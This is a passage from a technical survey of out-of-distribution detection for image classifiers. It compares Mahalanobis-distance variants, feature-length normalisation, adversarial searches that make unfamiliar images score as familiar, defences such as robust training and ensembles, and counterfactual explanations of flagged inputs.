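| $(1,0,0)$ | 36 | 18.06 | 17.94 |

The relative distance still flags $(1,0,0)$, which lacks the feature that marks its class. But it gives $(4,0,1)$ the same score as the class mean, although the ordinary distance flags that input most strongly.

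With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, replacing the ordinary distance with the relative distance raised AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. AUROC rose more on a vision transformer pretrained on other images, from 67.2% to 79.9%. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned that transformer on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

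Longer training doesn't always have this effect. On a network that classifies bacteria from DNA sequences, the ordinary distance reached an AUROC of 66.2% early in training, then fell to 53.1% while classification accuracy kept rising. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and ended at 69.0%.

The relative distance still assumes that all classes have the same covariance matrix. In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman and colleagues (2025) formally link this distance to a family of Bayesian mixture models and use the link to build more general detectors. These detectors improved on existing methods especially when the classes had different covariances and few training examples each.

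### When feature lengths vary

A shared covariance matrix is an average, so it is too wide for tight classes and too narrow for loose ones. Suppose that along one direction class A has standard deviation 1 and class B has 3. If they are equally common, the shared variance is 5. An unfamiliar input four units from the mean of A has a squared distance of 16 under A's own variance, but $16/5 = 3.2$ under the shared variance. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would be about 4.9, so a detector using the shared variance accepts this input.

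Müller and Hein trace such mismatches to the feature norm. If each class were Gaussian with many features, the norms within a class would hardly vary. In the SwinV2-B they varied strongly, both within classes and between them. To measure how far the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class departs from the shared one, Müller and Hein compute

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big], \qquad A_c = \Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma_c - \Sigma_{\text{within}})\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1/2}$$

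where $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and average the result over the classes. The value is 0 if all classes match the shared matrix. A class with twice the shared variance in every direction would contribute 1.

The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, replaces $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert$ both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring an input. The table shows how this change affected the covariance mismatch and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, averaged over five datasets.

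| Network | Mismatch, original | Mismatch, unit length | FPR@95, original (%) | FPR@95, unit length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Augreg, a training recipe that combines image augmentation with regularisation, produced features with steady norms and little mismatch, so scaling them to unit length only discarded information. But mismatch alone doesn't explain how the networks rank. EVA02-B14 has more mismatch than the augreg2 network, yet the original distance accepts less than half as many unfamiliar images on EVA02-B14.

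Across 44 ImageNet networks, scaling features to unit length reduced the average share of out-of-distribution images accepted as in-distribution from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped on 41 of the networks, and two of the three exceptions were augreg transformers. Scaling improved the relative distance less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. ViM, another detection method, averaged 41.9%. On the SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the share of NINCO images accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%, which matches the share accepted on the ViT-B16 with the original distance.

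Müller and Hein tested the effect of length by multiplying the SwinV2-B features of NINCO images by a constant and leaving the familiar features unchanged. When they doubled the features, the original distance flagged every NINCO image as unfamiliar, and when they halved them, it accepted every one. It also accepted a vector of zeros, which explains why it sometimes accepts images of plain colour or simple noise, since these tend to activate few features. The original distance failed on 10 of 17 kinds of such artificial images, while the version with scaled features failed on none.

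Scaling features to unit length removes a problem that other improvements don't. *MahaVar* adds a term to the distance for how much an input's distances to the different classes vary. Without unit-length scaling, adding this term helped, but the results were still worse than those of Mahalanobis++. However, normalisation can also hide a useful signal. Di Salvo and colleagues found that their detector worked better on features taken before the network's final normalisation layer, while competing detectors worked better on features taken after it. They argue that the layer evens out the variances, which suppresses the low-variance directions their detector relies on.

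### The same test, one direction at a time

In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) looked for properties of the familiar features that predict where the distance will fail. They presented a revised version, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Both versions use pretrained image networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and the same five unfamiliar datasets as Müller and Hein.

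For each principal direction, they compare the average term of the squared distance on unfamiliar and familiar images:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[t_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[t_j]$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means that unfamiliar images deviate more along direction $j$, on average, than familiar ones. Large values didn't guarantee good detection. A BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k had larger values than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K but detected unfamiliar images no better. This is possible because $\Delta_j$ compares only averages. If the scores of familiar images also vary more, the threshold must be looser to accept 95% of them, which can let more unfamiliar images through.

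Janiak and colleagues then computed the distance from only the first $K$ directions or only the last $K$, for increasing values of $K$. Some networks reached their best result with few directions, while others needed nearly all. "ViT In21k", a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K without fine-tuning on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, did best with only the lower-variance half, so including the higher-variance half made detection worse. The full distance accepted 53.2% of unfamiliar images on this network.

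The relative distance reduced this figure to 39.8%. It discards directions with a low Fisher ratio, but it can keep the low-variance directions where the signal lies. A direction that varies little inside classes can have a high Fisher ratio even if the class means are only slightly apart. Scaling the features to unit length made this network worse, at 57.7%, so its main problem seems to be how the distance weights directions rather than how long the features are.

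The relative distance had a lower average error on 15 of the 22 networks in Janiak and colleagues' full results, although they describe it as consistently better. It improved most on networks trained on ImageNet-21K without fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, but on DINOv2 the share accepted rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

### Local dimension and spectral slope

Two measurements of familiar features, taken together, tracked these differences best. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimates how many directions the features fill around a given point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside, so the dimension is 2. In a solid block the number grows eightfold, and the dimension is 3. If $r_j$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

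$$\text{LID}_k(z) = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

and Janiak and colleagues average it over the dataset.

The within-class spectral slope $s$ describes how quickly the variances of $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ shrink from the first principal direction to the last. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits their logarithms:

$$\log\lambda_j \approx a + s\,j$$

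A slope of −0.01 means each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before, so over 768 directions the first variance is about 2,000 times the last. With a slope of −0.005, the ratio is about 46.

Detection tended to be better on networks with a lower product $P = \text{LID}\cdot|s|$. Across networks, the rank correlation between $P$ and the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 0.85 for the ordinary distance, 0.72 for the relative distance and 0.74 for the marginal distance.

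Janiak and colleagues first propose a trade-off, but it doesn't explain why a lower product should be better. If familiar features fill few directions locally, unfamiliar inputs stand out only when the classes are compact, with a steep slope. A shallow slope is enough if the features fill many directions, because the extra dimensions help to separate unfamiliar inputs. By this argument, a network with few local directions and a shallow slope should detect poorly, yet it would have the lowest product of all.

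The revised version offers a more convincing account, based on how much the scores of familiar images vary. For a deviation $\delta = z-\mu_c$, let $p_j$ be the share of its squared length along direction $j$. The squared distance then splits into two factors:

$$d^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2\, W, \qquad W = \sum_j \frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}$$

Janiak and colleagues call the first factor size and the second stretch. If one familiar deviation of length 1 lies along a direction with variance 4 and another lies along a direction with variance 0.04, their scores, measured as squared distances, are 0.25 and 25. If the variance were equal in all directions, both would have the same stretch. A steep slope can therefore spread out the familiar scores and require a looser threshold. The link to local dimension is less direct, but adding it to the spectral measurements improved Janiak and colleagues' predictions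 of how much the stretch varies.

### Rescaling lengths by degrees

Unit length is one setting of a more general adjustment, which Janiak and colleagues call radially scaled normalisation:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

Dividing a vector $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Nothing changes when $\beta=0$, and every vector has length 1 when $\beta=1$. Lengths of 4 and 9 become 2 and 3 when $\beta=0.5$, and 16 and 81 when $\beta=-1$. If $\beta$ exceeds 1, the longer of two vectors becomes the shorter one.

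The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar datasets. The 2025 version predicted it with a regression on measurements of the familiar features, but trained the regression on results from other unfamiliar datasets. The ICML version uses only familiar data. It computes $P(\beta)$ for a grid of values $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_T$ and chooses the point between the two ends that lies furthest from their average:

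$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta_2,\dots,\beta_{T-1}} \left|P(\beta) - \frac{P(\beta_1)+P(\beta_T)}{2}\right|$$

The curve usually rises and then falls, so this normally selects its peak. On networks where the curve falls and then rises, it selects the lowest point instead.

The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images accepted (FPR@95) over 12 networks and five datasets. On the same tests, nearest neighbours accepted 40.1% and ViM accepted 38.2%.

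| Distance | Original lengths, $\beta=0$ (%) | Unit length, $\beta=1$ (%) | Selected $\hat\beta$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

Selecting $\beta$ rather than scaling features to unit length improved the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.7 points. The share of images wrongly accepted fell from 59.0% to 57.8% for near-OOD images and from 20.6% to 20.2% for far-OOD images. In a wider comparison of 21 networks, the average share was 37.2% with the selected $\beta$ and 37.6% with unit length. The selected $\beta$ did better on 13 networks, tied on two and did worse on six. On a large EVA02 network, the share was 40.2% with the selected $\beta$, 37.8% with unit length and 37.0% with the original features.

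Even a perfect choice of $\beta$ would leave most of the errors. In the 2025 version, Janiak and colleagues used the test results to find the best $\beta$ for each network and dataset. This reduced the average for the Mahalanobis distance from 39.2% with unit length to 35.8%.

### Does the geometry cause the failures?

A correlation across pretrained networks can show which networks are likely to fail, but not why. Networks with a low product may also differ in training data, training method or size, any of which could improve detection independently of the product. Many of the networks also belong to the same few families, so they aren't independent cases. Janiak and colleagues compared more than a dozen measurements, some on several covariance matrices, before combining two of them into the product. Because they found it through this search, it may predict less well on new networks.

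Changing $\beta$ avoids some of these problems because it changes the lengths of the feature vectors but not their directions or the network's weights. Any improvement in detection must therefore come from the new lengths. But changing $\beta$ alters the local dimension, the slope and the fit to a Gaussian together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the product. Across networks, a low product goes with good detection, yet the selection rule usually chooses the $\beta$ with the highest product within a network. The product therefore can't be a simple cause of errors, and reducing it isn't always right.

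Janiak and colleagues also changed the two factors of the distance separately. Rotating the deviations at random left their size unchanged but altered how much the stretch varied. Giving every deviation the same shares $p_j$ removed all variation in stretch. These results confirm the algebra for the spread of scores for familiar images, but they don't test the detection of unfamiliar ones. Janiak and colleagues also predicted that spread from local dimension and the shape of the spectrum. Their predictions tracked it only moderately as $\beta$ changed, with a median rank correlation of about 0.54 within a network.

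The two augreg transformers in Müller and Hein's comparison come closer to isolating the effect of training. They have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but were fine-tuned with different learning rates and augmentation. The original distance accepted 25.7% of unfamiliar images as familiar on one and 54.2% on the other, although the second classified ImageNet slightly more accurately. Fine-tuning alone can therefore make the distance fail. Scaling the features to unit length narrowed the gap from 28.5 points to 9.9, which suggests that varying feature lengths caused much, but not all, of the failure.

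## What happens when an input is optimised until its features look familiar?

The comparisons so far have used unmodified images and varied the network or the score. Another approach is to hold the network fixed and change the image. For a score $S$, the gradient $\nabla_x S$ has one entry per pixel value, equal to the rate at which the score rises as that value increases. Changing every pixel value slightly in the direction of its entry raises the score, and repeating this many times can raise it considerably. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the images.

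If optimisation can give a chest X-ray the features of an ordinary ImageNet photograph while it still looks like an X-ray, then very different images can share the same features. In that case, having those features doesn't establish that an input is familiar.

### A small step that helps detection

ODIN, a detector from 2017, changes the image to make detection better. As Lee and colleagues describe it, ODIN divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, and then moves the image one small step towards a higher top probability:

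$$S_T(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}} \qquad \tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big)$$

The detector uses the score of the changed image, $S_T(\tilde x)$. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S_T(\tilde x) \approx \log S_T(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log S_T(x)\rVert_1$$

so the step adds the sum of the absolute gradient entries to the score. This helps if the score changes faster with the pixels for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

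The small classifier shows why the temperature matters. At $(4,0,0)$ the top probability is 0.982, and its logarithm rises at a rate of only 0.018 as the first feature grows. At $(1,0,0)$, where the class feature is weak, the rate is 0.269. With $T=1$ a step would therefore favour the less familiar input. With $T=1000$ both rates are almost exactly 0.0005, so any difference in the step's effect on the two inputs must come from how strongly their pixels affect the features.

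The Mahalanobis distance also tends to change faster for familiar inputs, according to *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023). When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet, moving each input one step towards a smaller distance cut the share of images of house numbers that the detector accepted from 45.5% to 7.7%, with no other change to the method.

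However, they chose the step size using images from the same unfamiliar dataset. When they tuned the detectors on adversarial examples instead, ODIN could do worse than using no step. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN tuned this way accepted 87.8% of house numbers, compared with 79.7% for plain MSP and 37.3% for ODIN tuned on house numbers.

ODIN's step also seems to help less with new classes from the same image collection. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 20 TinyImageNet classes and used the other 180 as unfamiliar data. They found that ODIN's step gave no gain over MSP. They also tried scoring each image by how much its maximum logit changed after a step away from familiarity. This score had an AUROC of 81%, compared with 83% for the maximum logit itself. Among images with the same maximum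 logit, the change was similar for familiar and unfamiliar ones, so measuring it added little.

### From noise to a class mean

Lee and colleagues also optimised images until their features lay close to the mean of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The objective was simply

$$\min_x \; d^2\big(e(x), \mu_c\big)$$

The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier labelled them as the chosen class. In a second version, the search reduced the distance at several layers at once.

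Lee and colleagues' full detector nevertheless separated these images from real CIFAR-10 images better than its rivals did, in both versions. They report that the input step was especially useful here. A likely reason is that the step can barely reduce the distance for an image already at a minimum, but can still reduce it for an ordinary familiar image.

The images may also have been too close to the mean. If 512 features are independent and Gaussian, a familiar image's squared distance from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A squared distance near zero would be extremely unusual, but a detector that only checks whether the distance is small would accept it. Neither clue would help detect the images if the optimisation target were the features of a real familiar image instead of the mean.

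### An X-ray with the features of a photograph

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, used real images as targets. They started from an unfamiliar image and looked for a nearby one with the same features as a familiar image $x_{\text{ID}}$:

$$\min_x \; \lVert e(x) - e(x_{\text{ID}})\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } x \text{ close to the unfamiliar image}$$

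A chest X-ray, a CT scan of the lungs and random noise were each optimised to match the features of target images, drawn from a set of 1,000 ImageNet images. The X-ray still looked like an X-ray afterwards. On a ResNet-18, the average difference between the optimised input's features and the target's was usually less than 0.1% of the target's largest feature. A DenseNet-121, which has twice as many features, gave similar results.

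A detector that uses only the features cannot separate inputs whose features match exactly, but here they matched only approximately. On the ResNet-18, MSP separated the optimised images from the ImageNet ones with an AUROC of 50.0% when the search began from noise, 64.3% when it began from the X-ray and 63.3% when it began from the CT scan, so some difference remained in the last two cases. A distance that divides by the variance could magnify such a difference. For example, if the largest feature is 4, a mismatch of 0.1% is 0.004, which adds 0.0016 to the squared distance along a direction with standard deviation 0.1, but 16 along one with standard deviation 0.001.

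Liang and colleagues explain the result by counting. A colour image for this network has 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images. If the computer stores each of the 512 features in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{16{,}384}$ feature vectors, so some vectors must be shared by an enormous number of images.

Counting alone doesn't show that an X-ray can have the same features as a picture of Santa Claus, since all the images that share a feature vector might look alike. Liang and colleagues fill this gap by assuming, as a worst case, that unfamiliar images are assigned to feature vectors at random, but there is no reason to expect this of a trained encoder. Their experiment is better evidence because it found images that look different but share features.

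Optimising an image until its features look familiar doesn't show how often such images occur without optimisation. Suppose that one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and that a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. Then only about one in 1,900 accepted inputs is unfamiliar, so acceptance is good evidence of familiarity. If someone optimises all the unfamiliar inputs until the detector accepts them, the figure rises to one in 95, and acceptance is no longer evidence of familiarity. Familiar features are therefore informative only if nobody has chosen the inputs for their features.

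### A familiar score without matching features

The search doesn't have to match a whole feature vector, because a detector reduces the vector to one number. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this with Glow, a model that estimates how probable an image is. Glow's internal representation has as many dimensions as the image, and no two images have the same representation. The search could still change an unfamiliar image until its estimated probability matched that of any chosen photograph of a face. An encoder that loses no information therefore doesn't protect a detector if many different images have the same score.

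Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, applied the same idea to a strong detector, the Mahalanobis distance on a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. This detector separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0%, compared with about 96% for people. The squared distance is typically about 1,000 for CIFAR-100 images and about 2,800 for CIFAR-10 images, and Fort optimised small changes to images to raise or lower it. One change lowered the distance of a CIFAR-10 aeroplane from about 2,800 to 600, so it scored as more familiar than a typical CIFAR-100 image. Another raised the distance of a CIFAR-100 crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which shows that an unfamiliar score doesn't prove that an input is unfamiliar either.

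The maximum logit is easier to raise than to lower. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that raising one logit would be simple while lowering all of them might be harder, and Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed this. A single step could push the median maximum logit above 99% of the original scores, but no single step could push it below 99% of them. Repeated steps in either direction reversed the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. AUROC fell to 1% when the team made the unfamiliar images look familiar, and to 6% when they made the familiar ones look unfamiliar.

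The ranking held up much better when every image was pushed towards familiarity, because the scores of familiar images rose too. ODIN also pushes every image in this direction. Pushing every image away from familiarity destroyed the ranking, apparently because the scores of familiar images fell further than those of unfamiliar ones. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing which images are unfamiliar.

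### Realistic images that detectors accept

Noise and finely tuned pixel changes are unlikely to come from a camera. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, therefore limited the search to realistic images. They trained one image generator on house numbers and another on photographs of faces. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $u$, called a latent code, into an image, and nearby codes usually give similar images. Yoon and colleagues looked for the code whose image the detector found most familiar:

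$$\max_u \; S\big(g(u)\big)$$

The familiar data were CIFAR-10, which has no class for house numbers or faces, so a detector should have flagged every image. The table gives the AUROC (%) of three detectors before and after the search. CSI combines several scores computed from features a network learned without labels.

| Detector | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, after search | Faces, ordinary | Faces, after search |
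|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 16.9 | 79.6 | 4.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 |

The three detectors appear equally good on ordinary house numbers but differ greatly on the images found by the search. The figures after the search describe worst cases, because they include only the most familiar image from each of 5,000 searches.

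Some unfamiliar images get familiar scores without any search. One ordinary photograph of a face scored as more familiar under the Mahalanobis detector than all but five of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One image of a house number scored as more familiar than all but 69, and the search reduced that number to two.

The accepted images also depended on the detector. The Mahalanobis distance confidently accepted pink or cyan images. Detectors built in similar ways tended to accept each other's worst cases, while outlier exposure and CSI each flagged the other's. An image that one network represents as familiar may therefore be unfamiliar to another.

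### When the search includes the distance

Optimising an input only for its class score can also disturb feature directions that contribute little to classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested four kinds of adversarial example on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Detectors that used only such directions (principal components 10 to 512) found the examples almost as well as detectors that used every component, with AUROCs within half a point of each other.

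*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows that a search can easily remove such signs. It produces images so different from the originals that people can hardly recognise them, yet the classifier keeps the correct label with almost complete confidence. The first objective was to keep the classification loss low while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary images, MSP and energy flagged none of the resulting images. The Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, but only 70% of house numbers.

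Borji then changed the objective to include a small penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The share of images the detector flagged fell from 100% to 0%, while the classifier still labelled at least 99% of them correctly and the overall size of the change stayed the same. A second detector, with means and covariances estimated from other images, also flagged none. The search had therefore moved the features into a region that both detectors treated as familiar, rather than just exploiting an accident in one detector's estimates.

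The evidence that people can't recognise these images is weaker. In a pilot with five people, accuracy was 85% on the original images and 9% on images changed by about this much. But the participants saw images from the first search, not the ones optimised to pass the distance detector. If the penalty restored some recognisable content, the detector would have been partly right to accept those optimised images.

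Even against the first search, the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 43% to 50% of the images on a small vision transformer. On the ResNet-18, a nearest-neighbour detector that compares the directions of feature vectors flagged none. This suggests that the Mahalanobis distance had responded to unusual feature-vector lengths or to small displacements along low-variance directions, but Borji did not separate these two effects.

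### What the defences cost

If different networks accept different unfamiliar images, an image that several of them accept should be harder to find. Fort tested this by averaging the scores of two networks and optimising CIFAR-10 images against the average. The table compares this ensemble with one of its networks, with the same small limit on how much any pixel could change.

| Score | Networks | AUROC, ordinary images (%) | AUROC, optimised images (%) |
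|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One | 97.7 | 56.1 |
| Mahalanobis | Two | 97.9 | 68.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | One | 96.9 | 69.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Two | 97.7 | 78.6 |

Both measures help, and they work best together. The ensemble runs two networks on every input. The relative distance takes almost no computation, but it was slightly worse on ordinary images when Fort used one network.

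The relative distance may be more robust because it depends only on directions along which the class means differ. A search can make $(4,0,1)$ look familiar under the ordinary distance just by returning the third feature to zero, but it can lower the relative distance only by changing features that separate the classes.

The advantage was much smaller on house numbers. Optimisation reduced the relative distance's AUROC from 97.2% to 43.2% and the ordinary distance's from 99.4% to 34.5%. These results come from one fairly simple search, so a stronger search could lower all of them.

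Restricting the number of pixels had a larger effect. Fort's network enlarges the small CIFAR images before processing them. The AUROC of the ordinary distance fell to 41.3% when the search could change the 442,368 values of the enlarged image, but stayed at 93.1% when it could change only the 3,072 values of the original. This is consistent with the idea that extra pixel values give the search more freedom, although the comparison used only 32 images. A medical or driving system would have to give up fine detail for this protection, whereas CIFAR images have none to lose.

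Robust training is meant to change the features themselves. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) extended outlier exposure by optimising both the familiar images and the auxiliary outliers against the network during training. They then tested MSP on unaltered images, and on images that a new search had altered to make familiar ones look unfamiliar and unfamiliar ones look familiar. The table gives averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

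| Familiar data | Training | FPR@95, ordinary (%) | FPR@95, optimised (%) | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, optimised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 0.0 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Traffic signs | Robust | 0.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 4.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 5.5 | 54.0 | 98.3 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 56.5 | 100.0 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
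| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 62.0 | 92.0 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

Robust training nearly solves the problem for traffic signs, which are uniform and easy to tell from other images. On CIFAR-10, it barely reduces performance on ordinary images, but the detector still accepts more than half of the optimised ones. On CIFAR-100, it lowers AUROC on ordinary images by four points, and the detector still accepts 92% of the optimised ones. Robust training also requires a set of auxiliary outliers and a search at every training step.

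Training a detector to resist small pixel changes may not protect it against other kinds of change. Yoon and colleagues tested GOOD, a detector trained this way. Its AUROC on house numbers fell from 94.3% to 56.5% when the search could rotate, shift, resize and slant the images. CSI, whose training already includes similar transformations, kept an AUROC of 94.0%. Borji's penalty on the distance was also effective against a network with robust training.

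Another defence is to compare the features with the image they came from. An autoencoder compresses an image into features and rebuilds the image from them. If an X-ray had the same features as the picture of Santa Claus, the autoencoder would rebuild Santa Claus, and the mismatch with the X-ray would be obvious. Liang and colleagues propose this but leave testing it to later work.

The results of Yoon and colleagues suggest that checking how well an autoencoder rebuilds an input wouldn't be enough. An ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of only 8.0% on unaltered house numbers, because it usually rebuilt them more accurately than CIFAR-10 images. An improved version reached 93.5%, but this fell to 0.5% when they searched for house numbers that the autoencoder could rebuild well.

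## Can moving an input's features show why it was flagged?

A search that turns a flagged input into an accepted one can deceive a detector, but the change it makes can also help to explain the flag. The changed input is a counterfactual, the result of the smallest meaningful change after which the model would treat the input differently. For a flagged input $x$, that means looking for the smallest $\delta$ with

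$$S(x+\delta) \ge \tau$$

The word "meaningful" matters. Fort's slightly altered aeroplane satisfies this formula too, but it tells a person nothing about why the original looked unfamiliar.

### From far-OOD to near-OOD to familiar

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, turn an OOD input into a familiar one in two steps. They define far-OOD inputs as unfamiliar in both their class-separating and other features, and near-OOD inputs as unfamiliar only in the class-separating ones. Suppose the training data consist of red triangles and blue circles, and the input is a purple hexagon. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is near-OOD. Changing its shape then gives a blue circle, which is familiar.

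The example assumes that the classifier uses shape. If the classifier used colour instead, as Xu, Keuper and Kao's first network could, colour would be the class-separating feature and the two changes would have to swap roles.

To find the two groups of features, Keshtmand and colleagues compute the principal components of the data and search for a small subset that predicts the class well while the remaining components predict it poorly. They then fit Gaussian models to the values each group takes on familiar inputs. The first step changes the input to make its class-irrelevant features more probable, and the second does the same for the class-separating ones. Neither step requires the result to pass a threshold, so an input can still look unfamiliar after both.

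The tests used five small tabular datasets, four of them medical. The next table gives the AUROC (%) for separating real familiar records from the counterfactuals, so a lower value means the counterfactuals look more familiar. The last column gives results for an existing method that moves an input towards a typical example of another class.

| Data | Both steps | Class-irrelevant step only | Class-separating step only | Typical-example method |
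|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86.0 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 99.4 |
| Diabetes | 5.2 | 34.4 | 16.2 | 36.4 |
| Heart | 38.2 | 40.4 | 35.0 | 38.4 |
| Thyroid | 31.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Cardio | 91.8 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

A perfect imitation of familiar data would score 50%, although Keshtmand and colleagues treat lower scores as better throughout. Their diabetes counterfactuals score 5.2%, which means nearly all of them look more typical than real records do, much like the images that Lee and colleagues optimised to lie almost exactly on a class mean. By closeness to 50%, the two-step method clearly beats the typical-example method only on wine. The comparison also favours the two-step method because it measures familiarity using the quantities that this method optimises.

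Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that a large change in one group of features shows that this group made the input unfamiliar. This can mislead if the features have different variances. In the small classifier, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first two features and 0.1 for the third. Moving $(1,0,1)$ to the class mean $(4,0,0)$ takes a step of 3 along the first feature and 1 along the third. The first feature contributes 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance and the third contributes 100, so the shorter step removes most of the squared distance. Dividing each step by the feature's standard deviation would correct this.

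Searching over subsets also limits the method to data with few features, since 512 features have $2^{512}$ subsets. *Representation learning for OOD detection and explanation* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, applies the two-stage idea to images as well and reports more realistic counterfactuals than earlier methods. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2026), in *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data*, point out that ordinary counterfactuals may themselves be out-of-distribution. They propose a method for moving inputs between the OOD categories and test it on synthetic, tabular and image data. They report better explanations than existing methods, both by numerical measures and on inspection.

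### Distance to another class

A detector can also use the size of the change as its score. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, start from the idea that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes. If $c$ is the predicted class and $z'_y$ is a counterfactual feature vector that the network assigns to class $y$, their score is

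$$S_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{y\neq c}\frac{\lVert z'_y - z\rVert}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

The best results came from a version that uses the nearest training example from each of the other classes as $z'_y$ instead of locating the boundary. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a coarse substitute. The small classifier shows how much the substitution can matter. Its boundary is the plane where the first two features are equal, and the table assumes that every class 2 training example lies at $(0,4,0)$.

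| Feature vector | Score using the boundary | Score using the nearest class 2 example |
|---|---|---|
| $(4,0,0)$ | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $(4,0,1)$ | 0.94 | 1.91 |
| $(5,1,0)$ | 0.89 | 1.84 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | 0.32 | 1.84 |

The true boundary distance distinguishes $(1,0,0)$, the input with too little of its class feature, from the other inputs, but the nearest-example version gives it the same score as $(5,1,0)$.

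On CIFAR-100, the nearest-example version reached an average AUROC of 97.05% over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 81.95% for fDBD, an earlier detector that uses a fast estimate of boundary distance. A more precise boundary is unlikely to explain this gain. Stoica and colleagues also tried a search that finds closer counterfactuals by starting from the nearest example and swapping in only some of its features. This search did better than the nearest-example version on CIFAR-10 (93.5% against 91.3%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (95.3% against 97.05%). The nearest training example depends on the whole feature vector, including directions that the head ignores, so those directions may explain some of the score's success.

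Stoica and colleagues suggest that having more boundaries to measure helps on CIFAR-100. But using only the 25 most probable other classes still gave 96.85%, so most of the boundaries add little.

On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the new score averaged an AUROC of 92.55%, compared with 90.21% for fDBD. Most of the difference comes from OpenImage-O, where the new score accepted 1.6% of unfamiliar images and fDBD accepted 27.2%. On the other three datasets, the new score accepted more unfamiliar images on average (44.2% against 37.6%), although its AUROC was slightly higher.

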